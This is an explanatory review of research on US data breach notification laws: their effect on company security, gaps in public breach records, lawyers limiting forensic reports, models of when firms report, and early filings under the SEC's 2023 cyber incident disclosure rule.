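Murciano-Goroff used the age of companies' web server software as a rough measure of their diligence about security, since old versions tend to contain known security holes. When a browser requests a web page, the server usually replies with the name and version of its software, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, stores these replies. He collected them for 213,810 American companies with more than 50 employees, for the years 2000 to 2018, and used each version's release date to calculate how old a company's software was in any month.

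To measure the effect of California's 2003 law, he needed companies elsewhere that had no Californian customers. He used only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes, and left out the states that border California. He also focused on Apache, then the most popular server software, because administrators had to update it themselves. The main estimate uses about 14,000 websites, a small fraction of the full collection.

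After the law, Californian companies ran software about ten days (0.33 months) newer than it would otherwise have been, a 1.7% improvement on the average age of 19.4 months. The estimate rises to 2.7% assuming that all the companies that hid their version number were running the latest release. The improvement was between 6.6% and 7.9% at firms with more than 250 employees. Companies with Microsoft servers showed no effect, but the test would have missed small updates because those servers reveal only major versions.

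Although the sample is large, only one state had a law in this period, so anything else that made Californian web administrators more diligent after 2003 would count as an effect of the law. The published standard errors probably understate the uncertainty for the same reason.

Even if the law did cause the whole improvement, it can't have prevented many breaches. Murciano-Goroff estimated how the odds of a known hack varied with the logarithm of the software's age, and the coefficient was 0.17. This means the odds are 18.5% higher for software that is 2.7 times as old, not for each extra month of age, as he interprets it. Software that is 1.7% newer therefore has odds of a hack that are about 0.3% lower, or a little over 1% lower for large firms. Companies may have improved more in other parts of security, which can't be seen from a web server.

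For comparison, when a serious bug was discovered in Apache in July 2002, so many companies updated that the average age of their software dropped abruptly. Murciano-Goroff had to start his analysis after that month so that the bug's effect would not obscure the law's. Companies reacted much more strongly to news of a bug in their own software than to the prospect of embarrassment over a breach.

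Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose notification laws exempt encrypted data, according to Murciano-Goroff's summary. The exemption gives hospitals a reason to encrypt, since a hospital that loses a laptop containing only encrypted records doesn't have to notify its patients. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that the laws reduced the risk to shareholders by pushing managers to take real action against cyber threats. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

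Kim and colleagues also found that these companies later suffered significantly fewer breaches, as lawmakers had hoped, but Vaaler and Greenwood looked for the same effect and did not find it.

### Did breaches become rarer?

Vaaler and Greenwood took their breach data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit that has collected reports of American breaches since 2005. They counted the breaches and exposed records in each state and the District of Columbia for each year from 2005 to 2019, for a total of 765 observations. They used difference-in-differences to estimate how these counts changed when a state's law took effect, and did the same for identity theft complaints to the FTC. The table converts their coefficients and standard errors into percentages.

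| Outcome | Estimated change under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches, 2005–2019 | −4% | −24% to +21% |
| Records exposed, 2005–2019 | +16% | −71% to +356% |
| Identity theft complaints, 2005–2010 | −5% | −9% to −1% |
| Identity theft complaints, 2005–2019 | −3% | −8% to +2% |

The laws had no significant effect on the number of breaches or the number of records exposed. The fall in identity theft that earlier researchers found appears in the first six years but is not statistically significant over the whole period.

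Vaaler and Greenwood then analysed hacks separately from employees' mistakes, dropped the largest listed companies, ended the data at 2010 and at 2015, and controlled for other state laws on data security. They also tested particular provisions, including victims' right to sue. They found no significant fall in breaches in any of these tests. Requiring notice to an attorney general, the provision with the best record on identity theft, was associated with 2% more breaches (interval −25% to +39%). Attorneys general may be better at helping victims after a breach than at preventing further breaches, but the interval is too wide to tell.

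Vaaler and Greenwood describe their results as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data rule out all but negligible effects. The intervals in the table do not support this for breaches. They counted an effect as negligible if it was smaller than 36% of the outcome's standard deviation, and breach numbers vary so much between states that very large effects can fall below this cut-off. A law could cut the number of exposed records by 82% and stay within it. For the number of breaches, the cut-off is 6.75 a year. The database held a little over 9,000 breaches by early 2022, or at most about a dozen per state per year, so a law that prevented half of them could still count as having no meaningful effect.

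The study rules out a fall of much more than a quarter in the number of recorded breaches. Anyone who expected the laws to transform corporate security would have predicted a larger fall. But the improvement in server software that Murciano-Goroff measured would be far too small to show up in these data.

Several features of the data also make an effect harder to see. The database begins in 2005, so it has no years from before the law for California or for the eleven states whose laws Vaaler and Greenwood date to 2005. It sometimes assigns all the records in a breach to the state where the company is headquartered, not to the states where the customers live. Vaaler and Greenwood's list of statutes dates Florida's law to 2014 and those of Connecticut and Vermont to 2012, although all three states had notification laws before 2010. If the regressions use these dates, they treat some years with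 a law as years without one.

### Can reported breaches rise while real ones fall?

A deeper difficulty with counting breaches is that a database includes only those that somebody has discovered and made public, and notification laws are meant to make more of them public. In 2009 the legal scholar Jane Winn wrote that the wave of notices after California's law had made companies' inadequate security visible to the public for the first time.

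Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and 30% become public, so a database of public breaches records 30. The state then passes a notification law. Companies improve their security and breaches fall to 80, but 45% now become public, so the database records 36. Actual breaches have fallen by 20%, while recorded breaches have risen by 20%. If the share that became public had risen only to 37.5%, the database would still have recorded 30 breaches, and a researcher using it would have concluded that the law had no effect.

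There is some evidence of this. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a working paper by Bernold Nieuwesteeg, who used the same database for 2005 to 2012 and found that the laws increased the number of notifications, although companies still reported very few of their breaches. Fourteen states also began publishing lists of breaches between 2007 and 2018, which made it easier for the Clearinghouse to collect them.

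Vaaler and Greenwood tried to keep increased reporting from hiding a fall in breaches. Their method allows for growth in reporting that affects all states in the same year, but not for a jump in one state when it passes a law or opens a public list. So they repeated the analysis without the breach records that came from attorneys general, and again with only health care breaches, for which most records come from federal sources. Neither version showed a significant change. They consider it highly unlikely that a rise in reporting would exactly cancel a fall in breaches.

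The two would not need to cancel exactly, though, because the interval runs from −24% to +21%. Leaving out the attorneys general's lists also doesn't remove every breach that became public because of a law. Some companies write to their customers, the customers tell a local newspaper, and the Clearinghouse picks up the story.

Detection bias is a good reason not to treat the null result as proof that deterrence failed. It is a much weaker defence of the laws, because it could be used to explain any disappointing count. To show that real breaches fell, a researcher would have to know how much reporting rose, and nobody knows how many breaches went unreported. The timing of recorded breaches doesn't help much either. If reporting jumped at first and security improved later, recorded breaches should rise and then decline. Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates are 13% higher in the first year after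 a law, unchanged in the second and 11% lower in the third. These estimates fit that pattern, but none is statistically significant, and later years show no steady decline.

The laws can also bias breach counts downward. If they make some companies look less hard for intruders, recorded breaches fall while real ones do not. This could explain the fall that Kim and colleagues found. Their evidence on executives and IT controls is more persuasive on this point because it does not depend on counting breaches.

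Security spending may itself increase the number of recorded breaches. He Li, Sungjin Yoo and William Kettinger found that it reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones, according to Hydari and colleagues. Li and his co-authors think that skilled hackers take heavy spending as a sign of where the valuable data is. Better monitoring would produce the same pattern, since organisations that monitor more closely detect more breaches.

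### What the studies agree on

Nobody in this debate has shown that a basic duty to notify customers greatly improved security. Murciano-Goroff found an effect but calls it modest. Kesari is more favourable to the laws than Vaaler and Greenwood, but he expects little extra deterrence from a federal law that copied the states' basic requirements, according to his abstract (quoted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*).

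Where researchers did find a response, it was uneven. Murciano-Goroff found the strongest response at large firms, while Kim and colleagues found it at companies that relied heavily on sensitive customer data or operated under stricter privacy rules. This fits the deterrence argument, since these companies have the most to lose from announcing a breach. Vaaler and Greenwood did not see this pattern. When they excluded the largest listed firms, their estimated change in the number of breaches moved only from −4% to −5%, and neither figure was statistically significant.

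The sceptics mostly want to make a breach more expensive for the company or easier for outsiders to judge. Vaaler and Greenwood propose that a federal agency grade companies' responses to breaches from A to F, and that companies that notify late owe fixed damages when victims can't prove a loss. Hydari and colleagues suggest security standards that companies must meet before any breach happens, rewards for early investment, or stronger grounds for victims to sue.

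## What do breach notices record, and why do they leave so much out?

Vaaler and Greenwood could count breaches only because companies had reported them and somebody had kept the reports. Notification laws have produced a large public record of these reports. It shows fairly well how often companies announce breaches, but seldom how the attackers got in, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

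### Where the reports go

By 2026, 36 states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 published what they received, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). Some of the 21 post the company's letter to customers, some post a table briefly listing each breach, and some post both. HHS, the federal health department, also publishes a national list of larger breaches of health records.

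Two non-profits combine these registers into collections that researchers and journalists use. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, whose data Vaaler and Greenwood used, takes filings from 20 state agencies and HHS. One breach can produce a filing in every state where victims live, so its staff group the filings by breach. For the first half of 2026, they reduced 5,429 filings to 1,969 breaches. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a charity that advises victims of identity theft, keeps a separate count and found 1,803 breaches over the same months (*Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace*, 2026).

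The two collections differ even on whether breaches are becoming more common. The Clearinghouse's count was 10% lower than in the first half of 2025, while the Resource Center's rose from roughly 1,700, a total calculated from figures in its *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025). The Clearinghouse took its figures on 14 August, so its decline may shrink as agencies post more filings.

Victim counts are much less reliable. The Resource Center counted 11.7 million patients in the health care breaches of early 2026, but by 23 July the number in HHS data was above 28.8 million (HIPAA Journal, 2026).

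The worst case so far is the April 2026 hack of Canvas, an online platform that more than 8,000 schools and universities use for coursework. Its owner, Instructure, has never confirmed how many people were affected. A company usually has to report a breach only to the states where victims live, and not all of those states ask for a number. The Canvas breach therefore entered the public record as 15 filings from four states. Two of the filings gave counts, totaling about 18,400 people. A listing in Wisconsin mentioned 275 million, which was the hackers' claim.

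The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse includes the criminals' figure of 275 million in its total of 343 million people affected in the half-year, but warns that nobody has verified that figure. The Identity Theft Resource Center includes the same figure in a total of 471 million victim notices. More than half of each total therefore comes from the criminals, as did the only public total for the CenterPoint breach.

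### What researchers learned about trends

Newspapers and security companies often report that breaches are getting bigger. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested this in *Hype and heavy tails* with the Clearinghouse's data, which then held 4,571 breaches that became public between 2005 and September 2015. They used the 2,253 that came with a number of records, and separated negligent breaches, such as a lost laptop, from malicious ones, such as a hack.

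They first tried more than 20 formulas to describe the spread of breach sizes. The best was the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve and a few breaches are far larger than the rest. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, while the mean of the fitted distribution, calculated from their published estimates, is about 680,000.

To look for a trend, they let the centre of the bell curve move over time. They fitted a flat line, a sloping line and a series of curves with more and more bends, and compared them with a score called the Bayesian information criterion:

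score = (number of parameters) × ln(number of breaches) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The lowest score is best. A more flexible line always fits past data at least as well, so the formula adds a penalty for each extra parameter. The flat line scored lowest for both negligent and malicious breaches. It also scored lowest when they modelled the number of breaches per day, and they found no trend among breaches of 500,000 records or more.

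The paper is most convincing on headline figures. In 2014 the security company Symantec announced that the number of exposed records had risen by 493% in a year. Part of the rise came from a breach that early reports put at 200 million records and later ones at 3.1 million. Correcting that figure reduced the rise to 282%. Edwards and his co-authors used their model, which has no trend, to simulate 10,000 possible sets of yearly totals. Rises of 282% appeared in 17.6% of the year-to-year changes. The number of exposed records can nearly quadruple in a year simply because one or two huge breaches happened that year.

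The number of victim notices fell by 79% in 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but the first six months of 2026 then exceeded the total for 2025. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, a 2019 study of American breaches, found that one in ten breaches of more than 10,000 records exceeds a million.

The finding of no trend is weaker than it sounds, because the spread in breach sizes that explains the headlines would also hide a real change. With 781 malicious breaches, a sloping line would score better than a flat one only if it made the data about 28 times as probable. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the typical malicious breach could have grown by about 10% a year without passing that test, which would more than double its size over a decade.

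The number of breaches per day is also subject to the detection bias described in the previous section, since states were still adopting notification laws between 2005 and 2015. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that companies leave many breaches unreported. Because a large breach is harder to miss and more likely to fall under some state's law, there is reason to expect unreported breaches to follow a different pattern from reported ones. Edwards and colleagues make this point about large breaches themselves, but see no obvious reason for the pattern to differ.

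Their data also end in 2015. The Resource Center's yearly count reached a record 3,322 in 2025, 79% higher than five years earlier.

Edwards and his co-authors suggest that breaches may have stayed level because defenders and attackers improved at the same pace. They could not test the idea because the Clearinghouse had no field for an organisation's defences. For each breach, it recorded the organisation's name, type and location, the date the breach became public, the kind of breach, the number of records, the source of the information and a short description. The researchers hoped later research could add facts such as whether a company ran out-of-date software.

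### What a rule-writer would need

An official writing a security rule needs to know which weaknesses let attackers in, and whether organisations without those weaknesses had fewer breaches. The table lists such questions alongside what the registers usually contain.

| Question | Usual public record |
|---|---|
| Which organisation had the breach, and when did it report? | Recorded |
| How many people did it affect? | Often one state's residents only, sometimes no figure |
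| What kinds of data did the attackers take? | Usually recorded, but not in every state |
| How did the attackers get in? | Missing from most notices |
| What defences did the organisation have? | Rarely recorded, since state laws don't ask |
| How many similar organisations were at risk? | Not recorded |

To judge whether a safeguard should be required, officials need to know how many organizations lack it, including those that had no breach. Suppose that 100 hospitals report hacks in a year, and that 60 of them had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If 60% of all hospitals also lack it, the figure is no evidence that it helps. If only 1,000 of 5,000 hospitals lack it, then 6% of those were hacked, against 1% of the others, and the case for a rule is strong. Breach notices could have supplied the 60, but the 1,000 would have to come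 from a survey of hospitals that had no breach.

Most breach notices now give no information about the attack, though not long ago nearly every company included some details. The share without any rose from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024 and 70% (2,324 notices) in 2025, according to *When, Not If*, a podcast episode from the Identity Theft Resource Center. In the first half of 2026 it reached 76% (1,378 notices), the highest since the organisation began its reports.

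The Clearinghouse puts the share of breaches with no known cause much lower, at 33.8% in the first half of 2026, up from 22.6% in 2022. The two figures probably differ because the organisations define a cause differently. The Clearinghouse sorts breaches into broad types, so it can classify one as "hacking" knowing only from the letter that an outsider entered the network. The Resource Center looks for the attack vector, which is the way the attacker got in, such as a stolen password or a flaw in a program. This stricter measure is the relevant one for rule-writers, because a useful rule has to address something more specific than hacking in general.

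Some causes are missing because of how agencies publish breach notices. Agencies increasingly publish only a summary table without the company's letter, and the table usually omits the cause. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that the share of breaches with a public letter fell from 70% to 62% between 2022 and 2026, and it attributes most of the rise in unknown causes to this decline. But companies are also writing vaguer letters. Among breaches whose full letter is public, the share whose cause the Clearinghouse could not classify more than doubled over the same period.

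### Why companies write less down

State laws require few details about how a breach happened, so companies can leave the cause out of their notices. James Lee, the president of the Resource Center, blames the transparency problem on state laws that "simply do not work". The laws don't explain why companies want to leave the cause out.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) attribute these omissions to fear of lawsuits. American courts let clients keep their communications with a lawyer confidential, and extend this privilege to experts the lawyer hires to help give legal advice. A related rule protects documents a company produces because it expects to be sued. So after a breach, many companies ask an outside lawyer to hire the technical investigators and run the investigation. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49%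 of its investigations in 2020.

The protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give the people suing it the investigators' report on its breach, and another court later ruled against Rutter's, a convenience store chain. Many lawyers concluded that it was safest to have no report at all.

Schwarcz and his co-authors held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always asked investigators for a written final report, and about half routinely told them not to write one. One lawyer estimated that the share of his cases that produced a report had fallen from three-quarters before the Capital One ruling to a quarter or less. An investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

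Lawyers also shape the reports that do get written. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator described arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers kept security recommendations out of reports, because a company that followed only three of nine recommendations would look negligent if one of the other six could have stopped the next attack.

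The forensic reports that exist are also a biased sample. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company had been well defended or when no personal data had leaked, and several avoided one when the company's security had been very poor. A researcher who obtained every forensic report in the country would see a disproportionate number of well-defended companies, and might conclude that good defences often fail.

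Regulators get little more information. One law firm answers their questions only by telephone and never releases documents. Some lawyers cooperate fully with the SEC because their clients must deal with it for years, but see no point in complying with the FTC. One regulator had almost stopped asking for reports because companies so seldom had one, and said a summary was usually enough to decide whether a company had broken the law. That may be true, but a summary is much less useful for working out which defences prevent attacks, as insurers have found. One underwriter said her company had rebuilt its ransomware pricing in 2020 from "my understanding and not from real data".

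Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common the practice is. Forensic investigators also earn money from writing reports, so they have an interest in complaining when lawyers cancel them. But the lawyers described the same practice, even though it reflects poorly on them. The sample also covered 70% of the law firms that have relationships with more than two major cyber insurers, and insurers send these firms many of their cases.

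The link between missing reports and vague notices is an inference. A lawyer who won't let investigators record the cause in a private document is unlikely to disclose it in a letter to people who might sue. Notices also became much vaguer in the years after the court rulings, which loosely fits this explanation. Nobody seems to have tested the link directly, for example by comparing notices from companies whose lawyers ran the investigation with notices from companies that ran their own.

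The fear of lawsuits also seems greater than the danger. Few breaches lead to lawsuits, and courts dismiss many of those before the company has to hand over any documents. Schwarcz and his co-authors suspect that some law firms stress the risk because it keeps lawyers in charge. Lawsuits may therefore do too little to make companies invest much in security, as the previous section suggested, but still scare them enough to stop them from recording what went wrong.

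### When does it pay to stay silent?

A company can also report nothing. Uber paid hackers to delete data they had stolen on 57 million people, and the breach became public only in November 2017.

Laube and Böhme built a mathematical model of this choice in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, a 2015 workshop paper with a 2016 journal version. They were responding to a European proposal to combine compulsory reports to a government authority with security audits and penalties.

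The model has a regulator and two identical firms whose systems are connected, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it finds. When a firm reports, the authority uses what it learns to help the other firm protect itself, which makes the breach less likely to spread. The regulator decides how often to audit. An audit always finds any breach that occurred, and a firm that did not report it then bears the cost of disclosure and pays a fine.

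A report helps only the other firm, while the firm that makes it has to do the paperwork and, if the news gets out, suffers damage to its reputation. Laube and Böhme cite an estimate that companies lose an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. So without audits, neither firm reports, however large the fine set by law.

Call the cost of disclosure D, the fine F and the chance of an audit a. A firm that has found a breach compares two amounts:

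cost of reporting = D

expected cost of silence = a × (D + F)

It reports if the second is at least as large as the first, that is, if a is at least D ÷ (D + F).

Suppose disclosing a breach would cost a company $2 million, roughly what a company worth $100 million would lose if its value fell 2.1%, and the fine for staying silent is $5 million. A company that is caught bears both costs, or $7 million. If the chance of being caught is 10%, silence costs 10% × $7 million = $0.7 million on average, so the company stays silent. It reports only once the chance reaches 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%. If a company that was caught paid the fine but could still keep the breach out of the news, the threshold would be 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

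A regulator can therefore audit more often or raise the fine. If disclosure costs the company $2 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine would have to be $18 million to make it report, since 2 ÷ (2 + 18) = 10%. Audits are also expensive. Laube and Böhme use the example of Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012. If the fine equalled the cost of disclosure, the regulator would have to audit half of them, or 40,000 firms, in each period.

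Heavier enforcement also punishes honest firms, because an audit cannot show whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of their breaches, about the share that the best detection software missed in a 1999 test. In the example with a $5 million fine and a 29% chance of an audit, a company that reported everything it found would still pay an average of about $290,000 in fines per breach it suffered (20% × 2/7 × $5 million).

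Laube and Böhme's main result is that compulsory reporting lowers total costs only if breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure is cheap, firms detect most of their breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They point out that there was no empirical evidence for the last condition, and call laws of this kind "questionable" without it. If regulators enforce the law too strictly, firms can also spend more on security than the prevented breaches would have cost.

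A companion model in Laube and Böhme (2015), *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, lets firms divide their spending between preventing and detecting breaches. In the model, firms with a duty to report spend too much on detection and too little on prevention. This is the opposite of the worry that notification laws encourage companies to look less hard for intruders. Both could be right, depending on whether companies are audited. Without audits, a company that finds nothing has nothing to report, but with regular audits it risks being penalized for breaches it failed to find.

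Companies can send a notice that satisfies the law but leaves out the cause. The model excludes this option, so it gives a more optimistic picture than the interviews do. It assumes that a firm either reports or stays silent, and that every report is useful to the authority. An audit that checks only whether a notice exists would not discourage companies from leaving out the cause.

### Would confidentiality help?

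A regulator can also encourage reporting by lowering its cost. Suppose the company in the example could report in confidence, and this cut the cost of disclosure from $2 million to $500,000. The threshold would fall to 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 9%, so the company with a 10% chance of being caught would report, even without more audits or a larger fine.

The drawback is that the company would have much less reason to prevent breaches. If it still misses a fifth of them, each breach now costs it about $0.5 million on average in disclosure and fines, compared with $2 million under the $18 million fine, which would also have made it report. Customers would not learn of breaches either, so they could not freeze their credit.

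The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from liability when they share technical information about threats through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, and they keep legal privilege over what they share. CIRCIA has similar terms. Schwarcz and his co-authors think such laws miss much of the problem, because protecting what a company shares does little if the company never wrote down the cause of the breach.

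Companies may also hold back even when they are promised confidentiality. One insurer held review meetings after it had paid a claim, expecting clients to speak freely once their money was safe. They often did not, perhaps because the insurer could still refuse to renew the policy, and sometimes did. Lawyers were much more willing to brief the FBI by telephone, because they believed it understood their concern about privilege. Some were more guarded because the FTC often asks for anything a company has given another agency, which weakens any promise of confidentiality from the first agency.

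Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would protect everything a company writes while responding to a breach, whether or not a lawyer is involved. The company could share this material with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. Unlike earlier proposals for a cybersecurity privilege, it would not cover security reviews from before the breach, which plaintiffs need to show that a company was careless. In return, companies would have to disclose a standard set of facts. One version would require them to disclose what a CIRCIA report contains, including the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences in place, for every severe incident.

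A company that fills in the standard form still chooses what to look for, and the facts it reports could still help people sue it. The more ambitious version of the proposal would therefore take control of the evidence away from the company. The payment card industry already does something similar by requiring a certified investigator to examine any breach of card data and report to the card companies. Target ran two investigations after its 2013 breach, one for the card companies and one under its lawyers. It accepted that plaintiffs could obtain the first, but a court allowed it to keep the second private. None of the lawyers in the interviews ran two investigations, mainly because of the cost.

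Secrecy would also leave the public less informed. Edwards and his co-authors needed the Clearinghouse's data, which anyone can download, to show that Symantec's alarming figures could have arisen by chance. If confidential reports replaced public notices, only the agency that held them could do such work. The agency could publish causes and defences without naming the companies, but in an industry with only a few large firms, readers might easily guess which one was breached.

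## What has the SEC's cyber disclosure rule told investors and regulators?

Investors in a publicly traded company also want to know what a breach will cost and whether the business can keep operating. The SEC first tried to get them this information by issuing guidance to companies. In 2011 its staff pointed out that existing rules on risks and misleading statements could require a company to disclose a cyberattack, although no rule mentioned cyberattacks, and the Commission expanded on this in 2018. By the time the SEC made disclosure mandatory in July 2023, there was good evidence that guidance had not been enough.

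### What companies kept to themselves

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until someone else revealed it. In the other 86, the company treated the attack as immaterial.

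Share prices fell much further when outsiders exposed an attack that a company had withheld than when the company announced the attack itself. The average fall was 1.47% in three days and 3.56% in a month for exposed attacks, compared with 0.33% and 0.72% for announced ones. Earlier studies, which often found that breaches barely hurt share prices, relied mostly on attacks that companies chose to announce.

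The researchers explain the pattern with a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye. Investors can't tell a company that has nothing to report from one that is hiding an attack, so they mark down every silent company a little. A manager gains from silence when the attack would cost the share price more than this markdown. At the point where the manager is indifferent, the two are equal:

threshold loss = chance that a silent company is hiding an attack × average loss from hidden attacks

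The average loss from hidden attacks is 3.56%. Companies disclose losses between zero and the threshold, and these average 0.72%. If they are evenly spread, the threshold is twice that average, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives about 40%, so on this estimate managers announce an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened.

The 40% is a rough figure. The three-day returns give 45%, and some of the fall after exposure probably came from investors punishing the concealment. If that accounted for one percentage point of the 3.56% fall, the estimate would rise to 56%. The study may also exaggerate how much worse the hidden attacks were, because customers or hackers are more likely to expose a big attack than a small one, and small attacks that companies hid successfully are missing from the sample. It still found 47 cases in which a listed company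 withheld news of an attack, and the companies' own damage figures and an index of severity also suggested that the withheld attacks were worse.

A clear legal duty to report attacks seems to discourage insider trading. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an undisclosed attack where state law plainly required the company to report it than where the law left them more discretion. This is in some tension with Hilary's finding that insiders sold faster after states adopted notification laws, though strict and loose laws may have had different effects.

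The SEC (2023) explained in the text of the rule that its staff had found that companies' filings varied widely in what they said about the cause, scope and impact of attacks. Staff also found that some companies mixed cyber risks in with unrelated matters, where investors would struggle to find them. The weak filings that companies made under the earlier advice helped to justify a binding rule.

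### What the rule requires

The rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K. A company that judges a cyber incident material must file within four business days and describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, along with its actual or likely material impact. The SEC kept the ordinary securities-law test of materiality, which depends on what a reasonable investor would think important.

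The filing deadline runs from the day the company judges an incident material. A company that discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 March and judges it material on Tuesday 10 March must file by Monday 16 March, four business days later. The company may not unreasonably delay that judgement, but the SEC accepts that most companies will need more than a day to make it. If some of the required facts are missing, the company files anyway and amends the form within four business days of learning them.

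The SEC originally proposed requiring more detail, including when the company discovered the incident, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had fixed the problem. Some commenters objected that these details would help attackers, and the final rule dropped the requirements. That made the filings safer but removed the information that would have been easiest to compare.

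A company can delay filing only if the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. To request a delay, the company must contact the FBI or another federal agency promptly after judging the incident material, and the Justice Department must decide before the four-business-day filing deadline.

A second part of the rule applies every year, whether or not a company has had an incident. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, requires a company to describe in its annual report any processes it has for managing material cyber risks, how its board oversees those risks and what role its managers play.

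### Which attacks count as material?

V.F. Corporation, which owns clothing brands such as Vans, made the first filing on 15 December 2023, three days before the duty took effect. It wrote that it did not yet know the full scope of the incident and had not determined whether the incident would materially affect its finances. SEC staff asked it in January to describe all the material impacts, including any on its reputation and its relations with vendors. V.F. amended its filing two weeks later and reported no additional material impact.

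By the end of 2024, 26 companies had filed under Item 1.05, according to *Lessons Learned* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's review of the first year. Only seven named a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so later. According to JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates*, only the last of the 26, a restaurant company whose online ordering had been disrupted, reported a material impact on both its operations and its finances in its first filing. The others said that the impact was immaterial, had not been determined, or affected only the current quarter.

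On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for cyber incidents they had determined to be material. For incidents that were immaterial, or whose materiality they had not yet decided, he asked them to use Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all for other events. Otherwise, he warned, investors would "misperceive immaterial cybersecurity incidents as material, and vice versa", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions*. SEC staff then sent 14 letters to companies that had used Item 1.05.

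The companies moved quickly. The table takes its 2024 counts from Debevoise and its running total from a later version of Debevoise's tracker, as reported by ComplianceHub (2026).

| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 | Companies using Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 17 | 6 |
| Rest of 2024 | 9 | 28 |
| Running total by 21 May 2026 | 29 | 50 |

Item 1.05 filings more than halved in 2025, according to SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five trade associations for banks and securities firms. The running total implies an even steeper fall, with only three new companies added in the 17 months after 2024. Comparing counts this small is risky because law firms count differently, but every tracker shows the same shift.

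In July 2024, AT&T disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers had taken call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not determined whether the incident would materially affect its finances. SEC staff asked why it had used Item 1.05. AT&T argued that an incident can be material without having a material impact. The staff disagreed in an unusually long letter closing the review.

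AT&T's argument was reasonable, because a shareholder may well want to know that a phone company has lost nearly all its customers' call records, even if the company is so large that the cost will hardly show in its accounts. The staff answered that harm to reputation, customer relations or competitiveness can itself be a material impact, so a company that thinks an incident is important should be able to say why. According to Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*, several companies have since made much the same argument as AT&T, and the staff has not objected further.

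It is hard to know whether 29 filers in two and a half years is too few. About 4,700 companies are listed on American exchanges, so roughly one in 160 has reported a material incident. The number may be low only because large companies can absorb most attacks, but companies may also be judging their own incidents leniently. Of the 50 companies that made a voluntary filing, at least 45 never made a mandatory one, and investors can't read the internal memos that explain why.

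### What do the filings say?

Companies usually filed soon after detecting an incident. The median time to filing was 4.5 business days, and nearly half of the first 26 companies filed within four, according to Debevoise. The rule's deadline runs only from when a company judges an incident material, so many filed sooner than they had to.

Companies filed quickly, so their first reports lacked detail. Twenty companies reported that intruders had reached or taken data, but only six described the data in their first filing, and nine more did so in an amendment. Half of the 26 companies amended their filings at least once. Six said something about who the attacker was, and one of those first blamed a foreign state, then corrected this to a criminal group. None disclosed paying a ransom. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies were quick to report but gave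 only the bare minimum of detail.

The filings became more informative after the staff's statement, at least about which systems and data the attackers had reached, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). Seventeen of the 26 companies reported disruption to their operations, and in 14 cases the company's own efforts to contain or repair the damage caused at least part of the disruption. Security officials could use this finding, since a company that can isolate one system without shutting down the rest would presumably lose less.

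The rule does not require companies to say how attackers got in. Its wording covers only the nature, scope and timing of an incident, and the SEC said from the start that it did not want technical detail that would get in the way of a company's response. SEC staff still asked AT&T to describe the hackers' methods.

Tosun's earlier study, *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found that shares fell and trading rose when companies first disclosed a hack, but only briefly. The new filings can't yet add much because there are too few of them. If a company's shares typically move by about 3.5% over three days for unrelated reasons, the average across 26 filings has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points (3.5 ÷ √26). That is twice the 0.33% fall that Amir and colleagues found after voluntary announcements. A researcher would need about 450 filings to detect a fall that small, while 26 would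 be barely enough to detect a fall of 1.5%, like the one after outsiders exposed an attack.

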